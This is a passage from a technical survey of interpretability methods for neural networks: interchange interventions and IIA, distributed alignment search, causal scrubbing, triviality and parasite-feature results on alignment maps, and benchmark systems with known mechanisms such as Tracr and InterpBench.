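Checking every intervention soon takes a lot of computation. The version in Geiger and colleagues uses three shapes instead of two digits, which gives 81 possible inputs. Setting both intermediate variables from separate inputs allows 81³, or 531,441, combinations. For larger networks, researchers test a sample and report interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If researchers only swap in values from the same input, nothing changes and IIA reduces to ordinary agreement on the task. According to the Stanford AI Lab, networks can do a task perfectly and still score below 100% on IIA because they solve it differently from the proposed algorithm.

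IIA is weaker than the exact-transformation condition because it compares only outputs. In the alternative model of the two-pairs task, the variable D1 indicates whether the first pair matches but has no effect on the answer. A researcher could align D1 with a dead neuron, whose activation is always 0. Swapping the neuron's activation would never change the network's output, and swapping D1 would never change the model's, so every such test would succeed. But a neuron with only one activation can't encode whether two things match, so the alignment would fail the exact condition, which also compares intermediate values.

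A score slightly below 100% also leaves a choice of algorithm. Suppose a trained network treats one particular mismatched pair as a match and so gives a wrong answer. The XNOR model fits nearly every intervention, and a longer algorithm that includes the exception fits all of them. Geiger, Harding and Icard see some reasons to prefer the simpler one anyway. Simpler algorithms may predict more successfully in general, and the network's answer counts as a mistake only by comparison with the simpler algorithm, because the longer one prescribes that answer.

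### Variables that are spread across neurons

The example network was designed to have two neurons dedicated to B1, but training rarely produces such a neat arrangement. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that in a network trained on the two-pairs task, researchers could not align the algorithm's variables with sets of neurons. They succeeded after rotating the space of activations.

An example with two neurons shows why a rotation can help. Suppose a layer stores two variables, s and t, by giving its first neuron the activation (s − t)/√2 and its second (s + t)/√2. Neither neuron stores s alone. An input with s = 0 and t = 1 produces activations of −0.71 and 0.71, and an input with s = 1 and t = 0 produces 0.71 and 0.71. A researcher who wants to copy only s from the second input to the first can't do it by copying a neuron's activation. Copying the second neuron's activation changes nothing,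 because it is the same for both inputs, and copying the first neuron's activation changes t as well as s. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives s and t each their own axis. The researcher can then replace s, rotate the coordinates back, and run the rest of the network on activations of 0 and 1.41, which encode s = 1 and t = 1.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for such a rotation automatically. The researcher supplies the algorithm, picks a layer, and decides how many of the rotated coordinates each variable gets. The search starts from some rotation and performs many interchange interventions in the rotated coordinates. After each one, it compares the network's output with the algorithm's output under the same swap, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the disagreement. The network's weights stay fixed. Geiger and colleagues explain that reading the weights of the trained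 two-pairs network does not indicate whether it implements the algorithm, but a learned rotation makes the algorithm a constructive abstraction of the network.

Because the search fits the rotation to a set of interventions, a fair test needs inputs that the search did not use. Stanford NLP Group's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* runs such a test on the language model Alpaca, using a version of the method called Boundless DAS. The task was again to judge whether a price lies between two numbers. The group proposed four algorithms that would each solve the task, trained alignments for them at several layers and word positions, and compared their IIA on a held-out test set. Comparing IIA in this way ranks the candidate algorithms, which is more informative than checking whether a single algorithm reaches a threshold.

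A rotation will find a variable only if the network stores it along straight directions. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite an exception in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. These networks store each symbol's identity in the direction of an activation vector and its position in the sequence in the vector's order of magnitude, which is called an "onion" representation. As of 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable nonlinearly. This gives some support for using rotations, but methods that look only for linear variables are unlikely to find nonlinear ones.

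### One system, two graphs

A rotation replaces one set of variables with another that holds the same information. Geiger, Harding and Icard call any reversible change of variables a translation and show that it can alter the causal graph as well as the variables' names.

Their example uses the XNOR model and the alternative in which D2 calculates the whole answer by itself. The two graphs differ, yet anybody who knows D1 and D2 can recover the variables of the XNOR model:

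B1 = D1, B2 = XNOR(D1, D2).

If the first pair matches, the final answer D2 equals B2, and XNOR(1, D2) leaves it unchanged. If the first pair doesn't match, D2 is the opposite of B2, and XNOR(0, D2) flips it back to B2. The conversion is reversible, so each model is an exact transformation of the other.

However, setting B1 to 1 is simpler in the XNOR model, where one only has to replace a single function with a constant. To achieve the same thing in the other model, one has to set D1 to 1 and also rewrite the function for D2 so that it ignores the first pair and computes XNOR(A3, A4). No variable or group of variables in that model holds B1 in a form that the rest of the model uses. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that if anything in it represents "the first pair matches", it has to be this rewriting operation, which is much more abstract than a pattern of activations.

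The principle "No Computation without Abstraction" doesn't settle whether the second model implements the XNOR algorithm. Under it, a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. This is only a necessary condition, and it leaves open which translations to allow. Rotations are modest translations, but if every reversible change of variables counts, the condition becomes far too easy to meet.

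### Swaps that should make no difference

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published in 2022, also compares a network with a written algorithm. The researcher makes every swap that should leave the network's performance unchanged if the hypothesis is correct, rather than using the algorithm to predict a changed output.

A hypothesis consists of a graph of the network, a graph of the proposed algorithm, and a correspondence that assigns each node of the algorithm to a node of the network. In an example from *Causal scrubbing*, the input is three numbers. The hypothesis is that node A of the network computes whether the first number is greater than 3, node B computes whether the second is, and node D uses these results to compute whether at least one of the two is. Under the hypothesis, the third number and another node, C, are irrelevant.

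This hypothesis permits two kinds of swap. If A records only whether the first number exceeds 3, then its activation on (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 both exceed 3. If C is irrelevant, its activation can come from any input.

The procedure works backwards from the output and makes as many of these swaps as it can in a single run. For the input (5, 6, 7), D should be true, so the procedure randomly picks another input for which D should be true, such as (8, 0, 4). On that input, A should be true and B false. The procedure therefore picks a new input for A whose first number is greater than 3, such as (9, 1, 2), and one for B whose second number is at most 3, such as (2, 1, 8). C gets a random input from the whole dataset. A's second and third numbers also come from another random input, because they shouldn't affect A. The network then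 computes its answer from pieces of several inputs instead of from (5, 6, 7), but D should still be true if the hypothesis is right.

The researcher repeats this many times and measures the network's average loss, the quantity that training reduces and that grows as predictions get worse. The usual summary is the share of loss recovered:

(baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss).

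A score of 100% means the swaps did no damage on average, and 0% means they did as much damage as a baseline that removes the relevant information.

An unspecific hypothesis can easily get a high score. For example, the hypothesis that every part of the network matters in every respect permits no swaps, so it always scores 100%. A score is therefore meaningful only when considered alongside how specific the hypothesis is, and adding detail to a hypothesis normally lowers its score.

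### Brackets and repeated names

Chan and colleagues tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A balanced string has as many opening as closing brackets, and no closing bracket comes before its partner. They hypothesized that two attention heads check whether the counts are equal and the string starts with an opening bracket, and that a third head checks whether the nesting depth ever becomes negative. The hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss when they added details about how the first two heads get their information, 84% when they added details about the third head instead, and 72% when they added both. The most detailed version could combine pieces of up to 51 different strings in one run.

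The researchers judged the hypothesis reasonably but not completely accurate. A high score can hide an omission. An early version of the hypothesis left out the check on the first bracket and still recovered 88%, and adding that check raised the score to 93%. The percentage can also make a hypothesis look better than it is. At 72% recovered, the scrubbed network's loss was 1.22. A program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced", the share of balanced strings in the data, would have a loss of 0.57. The scrubbed network was still right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced", but its loss was high because it gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers.

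The second test concerned induction heads in a language model with two layers of attention and no MLPs. Suppose a text contains "Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs". On the standard account, a head in the first layer has marked the earlier "ley" as following "urs". An induction head in the second layer then looks for a token marked as following "urs", finds "ley", and copies it.

An attention head compares its query with the key at each earlier position to determine how much to attend there, then copies information from the values. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests the standard account of each of these three inputs separately. The account recovered 90% for the values, 79% for the keys and 51% for the queries, but only 35% when all three were tested together. The researchers then allowed the induction heads to use more information.

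| What the induction heads may use | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| The words themselves and the head that marks the previous word | 35% |
| All first-layer heads, with their attention replaced by attention from an unrelated text | 62% |
| The same, with the last three words available to queries and keys | 76% |
| The same, with four first-layer heads left intact for queries and keys | 91% |
| The 76% version, with three of those heads treated as copying the current word into the query | 86% |

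The researchers preferred the 86% version because it is more specific than the 91% one. The study is good evidence against the simple account of these heads, which is probably the method's most useful result here.

These percentages aren't comparable with those for the bracket checker, because the baselines differ. For the bracket checker, 0% is the loss after shuffling the correct answers. For the induction heads, 0% is the loss after giving those heads input from a different text, which raises the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. A score of 86% therefore means recovering 86% of that 0.053 increase.

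The hypotheses also differ in kind. The bracket hypothesis includes named checks, such as whether the counts are equal. In the induction study, the algorithm's graph is the network's graph with the supposedly irrelevant edges removed, and every remaining node just passes on its information. The 86% thus supports a detailed claim about which information reaches the induction heads and by which routes. The result is closer to a careful ablation graph than to an algorithm, because it does not test a rule that the heads apply to that information.

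### How false hypotheses pass

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests the method on artificial systems whose workings are known in advance. The method succeeds in the first test, where a system adds four digits in a fixed order and the experimenters test 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order. Every order gives the same total, so comparing outputs can't show which one the system uses. Scrubbing gives a loss of 0 for the correct order and for the one that only swaps the first two digits added. For the other orders, the loss rises with the number of intermediate sums they get wrong.

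The method fails when errors cancel. Another system in the same study is supposed to add up a list whose last entry is either +1 or −1, but its total is always 2 too high, so its average error is 2. The false hypothesis is that the system ignores the last entry, so scrubbing replaces that entry with a random one. In half of the cases the entry stays the same and the error is still 2. In a quarter, +1 becomes −1, which cancels the system's mistake and gives an error of 0. In the remaining quarter, −1 becomes +1 and the error is 4. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

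Looking at inputs individually would expose this, as would comparing the scrubbed output directly with the system's original output instead of the correct answer. In the discussion of the post, one commenter argues for the direct comparison. Another objects that researchers sometimes want to explain average performance, and that a direct comparison would penalise a hypothesis for leaving out random interference that doesn't affect the average. Both have a point, because the right comparison depends on what researchers want to explain. The direct comparison is better for finding out which algorithm a network runs, because a system that uses the last entry runs a different algorithm from one that ignores it, even when their average errors agree.

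Chan and colleagues describe other ways for a wrong or incomplete hypothesis to pass. If two features nearly always occur together in the data, scrubbing can't distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. Some networks contain parts that suppress a rule of thumb on inputs where it fails. On inputs where the rule works, these parts only worsen performance, so a hypothesis that leaves them out can look complete. The dataset also limits the test, because a swap requires a second input with the right property and the dataset may not contain one. To catch incomplete hypotheses, the researchers suggest letting an adversary add whatever details change the scrubbed result the most.

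A hypothesis can also be true but vague. One with a single node labelled "sorts the list" fits any network that sorts, whatever method it uses. To test whether the network uses quicksort, the researcher has to give the steps of quicksort their own nodes. Scrubbing can then reject the hypothesis if the network sorts in some other way.

Middling scores are hard to interpret even without these problems. A few months after publication, one of the method's developers wrote of the percentages, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", and suggested judging explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as constructing inputs that fool the network. In a later review, the developer still considered the metric the most reasonable available, but doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy model.

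### From arrows to a rule

Testing a written algorithm can distinguish the AND and OR networks, which had the same ablation diagram. Suppose a researcher proposes that the output of the OR network is h1 AND h2. The researcher gives h1 its value from a random second input, which makes all four combinations of h1 and h2 equally likely, and compares the network's output with that of the proposed rule. AND and OR give the same output only when h1 and h2 are equal, so the proposal has an IIA of 50%, while the correct rule, h1 OR h2, has an IIA of 100%.

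The researcher intervenes on the network exactly as in resampling h1, which left both networks with 75% accuracy and so could not distinguish them. This test provides more information because the researcher uses a rule to predict each new output, whereas the ablation study only counted how often the output remained correct. When a proposal passes, the researcher has experimental support for both the named variables and the stated way of combining them, which is most of what articulation requires.

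However, the researcher has to supply the variables and the rule. DAS can find where a network stores B1 only after someone has thought of B1, and neither method can identify the right algorithm if it isn't among the candidates. The result also depends on the alignment map. If the map is allowed to swap 0 and 1 in both units and in the output, the AND rule passes on the OR network with an IIA of 100%. This swap is harmless because the two descriptions are the same rule in different notation, but a more flexible map can do much more than change the notation.

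## Proofs that the intervention test can be passed too easily

An alignment map specifies which activations correspond to which variables in a proposed algorithm, so every test of the algorithm also tests the map. A sufficiently complicated map can produce agreement between the algorithm and the network, whatever the network does.

Philosophers faced a version of this problem decades ago. Geiger, Harding and Icard recall the "triviality" arguments of Hilary Putnam and John Searle against the view that a system performs a computation whenever someone can label its states to fit. On that view, even the warming rock is a NOT gate. Many philosophers expected a causal requirement to solve the problem, and causal abstraction makes that requirement precise. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that causal abstraction isn't enough without limits on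 the map.

### Any algorithm that solves the task

The theorem allows the map to be any reversible function of a layer's activations, however complicated. But it only allows interventions that swap in values the network can produce from actual inputs, including through earlier swaps.

There are five assumptions. The possible inputs are countable, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as sentences and digital images can. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so no layer loses information. At every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that leads to it. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron and leave at least one spare in every layer. Finally, the network solves the task. Every algorithm for the task then has an alignment map under which it matches the network on all permitted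 interventions.

The last assumption limits what "every algorithm" means. A network that adds can't match an algorithm that multiplies, because their outputs differ even without any intervention. But the theorem implies that causal abstraction can't distinguish between different ways of getting the same answers, which it was supposed to do.

The other assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps all its inputs distinct, if one ignores numerical rounding. Some language models can't produce every word in their vocabulary, which would violate the third assumption, but this seems rare in practice.

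### How the map does the work

The adding network from the previous section illustrates the proof. Suppose its inputs are single digits and the map gives one layer two new coordinates, each of which encodes the entire input. On (1, 3, 5) both coordinates are 135, and on (4, 5, 6) both are 456. The first coordinate stands for S, the sum of the first two numbers. To copy S from the second input into the first, the researcher changes the coordinates from (135, 135) to (456, 135).

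No ordinary input produces two codes that disagree, so the map can translate such a pair into any activations. The pair is enough to compute the algorithm's output. The first code gives S = 4 + 5 = 9, the second gives the remaining number, 5, and the total is 14. The map therefore translates (456, 135) into activations that make the network output 14.

A rival algorithm might add the last two numbers first. Copying its intermediate sum should give 1 + (5 + 6) = 12, so a different map translates (456, 135) into activations that lead to 12. An algorithm that finds the total in one step and then copies it should give 15, so a third map translates the same pair into activations that lead to 15. The network is the same in all three cases. Each map in effect contains a table of its algorithm's answers, so the map runs the algorithm and the network only outputs the result.

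The map must also be reversible, so it can't send two mismatched pairs to the same activations. Activations vary continuously, so a pattern that clearly leads to 14 has uncountably many neighbours that also do. There are only countably many pairs, so each can be given its own pattern. If the algorithm has variables in several layers, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer and uses the spare coordinates to carry forward the information needed later.

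### Untrained networks that pass

A map like this is an extreme case of overfitting. The theorem guarantees that it exists, but not that anyone could learn it from examples or that a learned version would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity and measured their IIA, the share of swaps on which network and algorithm agree, on held-out data. The simplest maps picked out individual neurons, the next were rotations like those in DAS, and the most complex were RevNets, neural networks that can also run backwards.

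One experiment used a version of the two-pairs task in which each object is a list of four numbers. A network with three layers of 16 units learned to answer more than 99% of cases correctly. With rotations as the map, the algorithm that compares each pair separately had a much lower IIA in the third layer than in the earlier ones. Earlier work had found the same pattern, which seems to show where in the network the comparisons are easy to find. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, the drop disappeared and IIA was close to perfect in every layer. On untrained networks, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%, where guessing would give about 50%.

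The exception was an algorithm that copies the first object into a variable and does everything else in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. This seems to contradict the theorem, so the researchers checked which of its assumptions had failed. They found no two inputs with identical activations among 1,280,000 samples, which suggests that the network keeps its inputs distinct. When they trained the RevNet on only 1,000 swaps, it reached over 99% on those swaps, but with the full training set it never got above 55%. They concluded that the RevNet was too small to fit the map that the proof describes. By the first layer, the closest pairs of inputs that gave the same two comparisons were about twenty times closer together than the closest pairs that did not. The network had nearly merged inputs that differ only in ways irrelevant to the comparisons, which made them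 hard for a map of limited size to separate again. So a test with a RevNet of this size can still rule out some algorithms, although nobody knows in advance which ones.

The second experiment tested language models on indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver is the first or the second person named, then outputs the other name. The models were Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million weights, and only the larger ones learn the task. However, a RevNet aligned the algorithm with randomly initialised models of every size, with an IIA of 100%.

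The theorem doesn't cover this result, because an untrained model doesn't solve the task. The result is possible because IIA measures the model's output after a swap between different sentences, and on those the reversible map can supply the correct name. If both inputs were the same sentence, the swap would change nothing, the map would return the original activations, and the model would give its usual useless answer.

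### Simpler maps as training proceeds

The results for trained models are more encouraging. The 410-million-weight Pythia model begins to learn the task at about step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet gets a nearly perfect IIA before, during and after that point, so its score can't be used to tell whether the model has learned the task. RevNets with one or two layers reach 100% only later in training. Rotations come close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rises roughly as the model's accuracy does.

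A natural interpretation is that early in training the map has to identify the pattern of names almost by itself, but later the network computes something close to the algorithm's variable and the map only has to locate it. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think that the model stores the variable linearly, but they can't justify it formally. Even rotations sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

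The trained and untrained models differed more sharply when the names were new. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When the researchers used entirely different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, the RevNet still scored 100% and the rotation did reasonably well. A map should work on unfamiliar names if it has found a variable the network computes for any name, but not if it has memorised how to handle particular names such as "Juana". This is good evidence of a real difference between the two models, which a single IIA score on familiar names does not show.

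### Why not just use linear maps?

Restricting maps to rotations blocks the construction in the proof, but the restriction is only safe if networks store their variables linearly, and researchers have no guarantee that they do. Sutter and colleagues cite work in which language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. If a network stores a variable in a way that no rotation can isolate, a low IIA will count against an algorithm that the network runs. Researchers can allow more complex maps to avoid this, but then a high IIA may come from the map. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

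The evidence about how networks store variables can also change. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention a language model trained on records of Othello games. One group found a nonlinear representation of the board in the model, and another later found a linear one. In neuroscience, some researchers think linear maps from brain activity to a model's variables are too permissive, while others think they may be too strict.

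Probing, an older method, had the same difficulty. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A powerful probe may itself learn the property instead of finding it in the network. Researchers proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, penalising its complexity, or plotting accuracy against complexity, but they never agreed on how much accuracy should justify added complexity. Interventions were supposed to improve on probing, among other methods, but Sutter and colleagues argue that the choice of alignment map brings the same problem back. They advise deciding case by case, using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear variables and otherwise weighing accuracy against complexity.

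### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also produce false matches. The maps do this by combining two unrelated directions in activation space. One direction separates different kinds of input, and movement along the other changes the output.

A toy version of their leading example has a layer with two activations, g and n. The value of g is −1 after a masculine subject and 1 after a feminine one. The value of n is −1 after a singular subject and 1 after a plural one. Later layers choose "is" when n is negative and "are" when it is positive, and they ignore g completely. Now replace g and n with the coordinates

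a = g and b = n − g.

This is a reversible linear map, since n = a + b. The table shows what happens when a researcher swaps the value of a between "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter".

| Run | g, n | a, b | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | −1, −1 | −1, 0 | is |
| Woman | 1, −1 | 1, −2 | is |
| Man, with a from woman | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | are |
| Woman, with a from man | −1, −3 | −1, −2 | is |

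After each swap, the verb is plural if a came from a feminine subject and singular if it came from a masculine one. The swaps therefore make a look like a variable through which gender controls the verb's number, a mechanism the network doesn't have. Gender affects n only when the researcher changes a, holds b fixed and translates back.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call a match of this kind a parasite feature, and they prove that a suitable linear map exists under three assumptions. Some direction must separate the two classes of input with a clear margin, and some direction must steer the output reliably once an activation passes a threshold. The third assumption makes the two compatible. The map has to stretch the difference between the classes until it carries any activation across the steering threshold, but it mustn't do the same when both inputs belong to one class. The theorem therefore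 requires that the two directions are not parallel and that

gap / spread > (m + s) / 2d.

Here gap is the smallest distance from any activation to a steering threshold, spread is the largest difference within a class along the separating direction, m is the largest activation along the steering direction, s is the steering threshold, and d is the margin between each class and zero along the separating direction. The condition is easy to meet when the classes are tight and well separated. In the toy example the spread is zero.

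The proof also relies on a fourth condition, that the unaltered network already gives the algorithm's answers. A swap within a class doesn't change the output, so it would preserve any mistake. The toy network outputs "is" after "The woman", where the gender algorithm requires "are", so running the unaltered network would expose this parasite. A parasite is harder to detect when the proposed algorithm gives the same answers as the unaltered network.

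Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations, but because a rotation can't stretch distances, their theorem requires the classes to be much farther apart relative to activity along the steering direction.

### From verb agreement to carrying the one

The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, which rotate the whole activation space and then apply a second linear map to two of the coordinates. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained these maps on Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion weights, to make the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. The swaps had strong effects on held-out sentences, generally stronger than those of rotations alone.

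In another model, Qwen2-1.5B, the best of these maps raised the odds of the intended verb form over the other form by a factor of about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map reached about 12. Rotations alone may therefore have found a parasite, though the researchers leave the explanation open.

To see what the maps had combined, they moved prompts to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded how the output changed. The masculine and feminine prompts separated along one diagonal, while moving a prompt along the other changed the output. For comparison, they trained the same kind of map on real agreement between a singular or plural subject and its verb. There the prompts already lay in the regions that produce their own verb forms, so the same direction could both separate the prompts and change the output.

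The other main experiment is more troubling because it concerns a plausible algorithm, unlike one in which gender determines the number of an English verb. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4, writes 1, and carries 1 to the tens. In a 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller and colleagues suggested that language models might have a similar carry variable. If so, replacing the carry variable for "27 and 64" with the one from "18 and 11", where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

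Llama-3.1-8B answers over 99% of such sums correctly, but rotations had failed to find the carry variable. The more flexible maps found a two-dimensional subspace at layer 20 where interventions produced the right changes with high accuracy. Judged by IIA alone, this would be strong evidence that the model carries the one and stores the carry in that subspace.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues then removed the subspace from the activations and let the model continue. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces gave 99.12%, with a variation of 0.13 points over ten trials. The loss is larger than that variation, so the subspace may contribute slightly, but the loss is far too small for every sum with a carry to depend on it. The researchers caution that language models can compensate for missing parts, as backup heads do. Accuracy might therefore stay high even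 if the model normally uses the subspace.

A different check avoids this problem. Maps were trained on the same distinction between sums with and without a carry, but with the carry changing the answer by an amount from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Every version worked at least 96.6% of the time. It is hard to believe that Llama has a mechanism for adding 7 to the total whenever the ones digits sum to more than 9, let alone nine such mechanisms. The success of the original map is therefore very weak evidence about how Llama adds. The model may still have a real carry variable, perhaps a nonlinear one, but this subspace is poor evidence for it.

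The argument is weakest in its definition of a parasite. A match counts as one only if the two directions are causally independent in the network, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues concede that they use "causally independent" informally. They offer two signs of independence, either of which should normally be enough. The directions may concern unrelated things, such as gender and verb number, or moving along one may have no effect on how the network responds to the other. A match can lack both signs and still be a parasite. Carrying and addition are obviously related, so the judgment there has to rest on experiments like the ones with ±1 to ±9.

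### The dispute over dormant directions

Researchers had argued about a similar effect two years earlier. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024), Makelov, Lange and colleagues called it an interpretability illusion. As Sutter, Yao and colleagues summarise it, the illusion also combines two directions. One separates the inputs but doesn't affect the output. The other is dormant, meaning it doesn't distinguish the inputs in ordinary use but would change the output if activated.

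Suppose that an activation c is −1 or 1 depending on the input, and later layers ignore it. A second activation d is 0 on every ordinary input, but the network would change its answer if d rose to 1. A researcher runs the network on an input with activations (c, d) = (−1, 0) and replaces their component along the diagonal (1, 1) with its value from an input with activations (1, 0). The result is (0, 1), and the answer changes. A rotation of the activation space is enough to make this swap. The diagonal appears to carry a variable that determines the answer, but the network never uses d on ordinary inputs.

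Makelov and colleagues consider such results unfaithful because they exploit directions that the rest of the network ignores. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this isn't a defect in itself, because the direction in which earlier layers write a variable may partly overlap with directions that later layers ignore. For example, earlier layers might store a variable by setting both activations to −1 or both to 1, while later layers read only d. The network then stores the variable exactly along the diagonal, even though half of what a swap changes has no effect. According to Sutter, Minder and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argued that the illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating a swap, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causality. The two sides of the dispute overlap, since Atticus Geiger is an author of both the Makelov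 paper and the reply.

The reply is a sound objection to a blanket ban on ignored directions, but it doesn't make the original example faithful. In that example d never varies on ordinary inputs, whereas in the second example it varies with the variable. A researcher can tell the two cases apart by observing the network on ordinary inputs.

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025), by Grant and colleagues, treats this difference as a general concern. An intervention may activate directions that are inactive in normal operation, creating activations that the network never produces by itself. Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless cases, where the unusual part of the activation has no effect, from pernicious ones, where it activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

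Checking for unusual activations would catch the swap that produced (0, 1), but it can miss parasite features, which may steer through a direction that is always active. In the gender example, giving "The man" the value of a from "The woman" produced g = 1 and n = 1. The toy network has the same activations after "The women", so they are within the normal range, though wrong for that swap. Sutter, Yao and colleagues therefore prefer to object to the missing causal link between the two directions, and they treat Makelov and colleagues' illusions as a special case.

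### Testing the map as well as the algorithm

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* treats the choice of map as part of the claim, so "Llama implements the carry algorithm" is incomplete without a specified class of permitted maps. The triviality theorem is then a reason to reject one very large class of maps, not a refutation of causal abstraction. That seems right, but no class of maps is known to admit every real variable and exclude every false one. The experiments with ±1 to ±9 show that even a small extension of the rotations is too permissive in some places, and rotations found nothing for carrying.

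Geiger, Harding and Icard propose to approach such questions through generalisation and prediction. In their view, a mapping is justified if it helps researchers predict what the network will do in cases they didn't use to find the mapping. The test with new names supports this idea, since the match with the trained model held for the new names and the match with the untrained model failed.

But parasites can also generalise to new words. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map on Llama-3.1-8B, using sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding", to make the topic, food or entertainment, control whether the model labelled the sentiment positive or negative. None of the nouns and adjectives in the test sentences had appeared in training, yet the swaps raised the likelihood of the intended label relative to the other about 37-fold. Testing on new words exposes a map that has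 memorised particular words, but a parasite can pass because it depends on a general distinction that the network does make, such as food versus entertainment.

The value of the proposal depends on which predictions count. The carry parasite would do well on predictions about swaps in new sums, because its separating direction distinguishes sums with a carry from sums without one, but it would do badly on the prediction that the model needs the subspace to add. Testing that prediction requires an ablation. An ablation alone can't show what a part computes, but it can cast doubt on a variable that an interchange intervention seems to have found. Sutter, Yao and colleagues ask for checks of this kind before anyone treats a high score as a discovery, though they don't offer a sufficient set. They don't want researchers to give up on flexible maps, since simple ones may miss what a network does.

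## Small systems where every candidate explanation can be checked

Researchers rarely know which algorithm a language model runs, so they can't check whether a test has accepted the right one. In some small systems, people designed the mechanism, so researchers can compare it with what a method finds. Other small systems are trained networks with so few parts that researchers can list every candidate explanation and count how many pass the test.

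### A microprocessor and three video games

Engineers understand the MOS 6502, the microprocessor in the Apple I, down to its individual transistors. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a detailed simulation of the chip with methods that neuroscientists use on brains. In one experiment, they forced each of its 3,510 transistors to stay on, one at a time, and started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They recorded a failure if the chip never drew a game's first frame.

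| Games lost | Transistors |
|---|---|
| all three | 1,560 |
| two | 200 |
| one | 186 |
| none | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Jonas and Kording consider it "grossly misleading" to conclude that some of the 186 are Donkey Kong transistors, because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as addition, that aren't specific to any game. Suppose that a transistor helps to carry the 1 in binary addition, and that forcing it on makes the chip carry every time. A game then fails only if its start-up code depends on a sum in which nothing should be carried. If Donkey Kong's code depends on such a sum, the game needs this transistor, but we can't learn from this that the transistor handles carrying, and it is a poor guide to what a fourth game needs.

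The experiment was cruder than most ablation studies of neural networks, because its only outcome was whether a picture appeared. Jonas and Kording think their lesions would have been far more meaningful if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running, for example by making it repeat one arithmetic operation. They also note that someone who knew processors contain adders could have looked for one. Both suggestions would make the lesion experiment more like an interchange intervention, with inputs chosen to test a hypothesis about one part.

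### Transformers with a known program

Transformers can also have a designed mechanism. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLPs can do. One program sorts a list of different numbers, such as 7, 2, 5. For each number, the first attention layer and MLP count how many numbers in the list are no greater than it. The count is 3 for the 7, 1 for the 2 and 2 for the 5. The second attention layer then moves each number to the position given by its count.

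Unlike trained transformers, compiled ones have mostly zero weights and give each variable its own part of the residual stream. To make them more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a compression of the residual stream to preserve both the final output and the output of every layer. The compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The original stores a number's target position by setting one of several dimensions to 1, whereas the compressed model seems to store it as a single quantity. So even training that rewards a network for copying a known mechanism can change the mechanism, and the original program is then no longer an exact reference for checking explanations of the network.

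In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to contain known circuits, 85 of them from Tracr programs. They began with an existing method that rewards a network for matching the known algorithm under interchange interventions. This method only intervenes on parts that represent the algorithm's variables, so the other parts can still affect the output. Suppose the algorithm computes 3x + 2. A network could compute this in one node, add x in a second and subtract x in a third. Its answers would be right, and swapping the first node's value would always have the predicted effect. But swapping the value of the second or third node alone would change the output, even though neither node matches a step in the algorithm.

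Gupta and colleagues therefore also penalised the network whenever a swap in one of the supposedly irrelevant parts changed the output. They trained the 16 models in their main evaluation until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on held-out inputs. Even then, zeroing some parts outside the circuits affected the output. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the circuits may not be entirely true, but point out that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. If a part contributes the same amount on every input, zeroing removes that contribution, but a swap leaves it unchanged and so can't detect the part.

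### Finding the edges and reading the program

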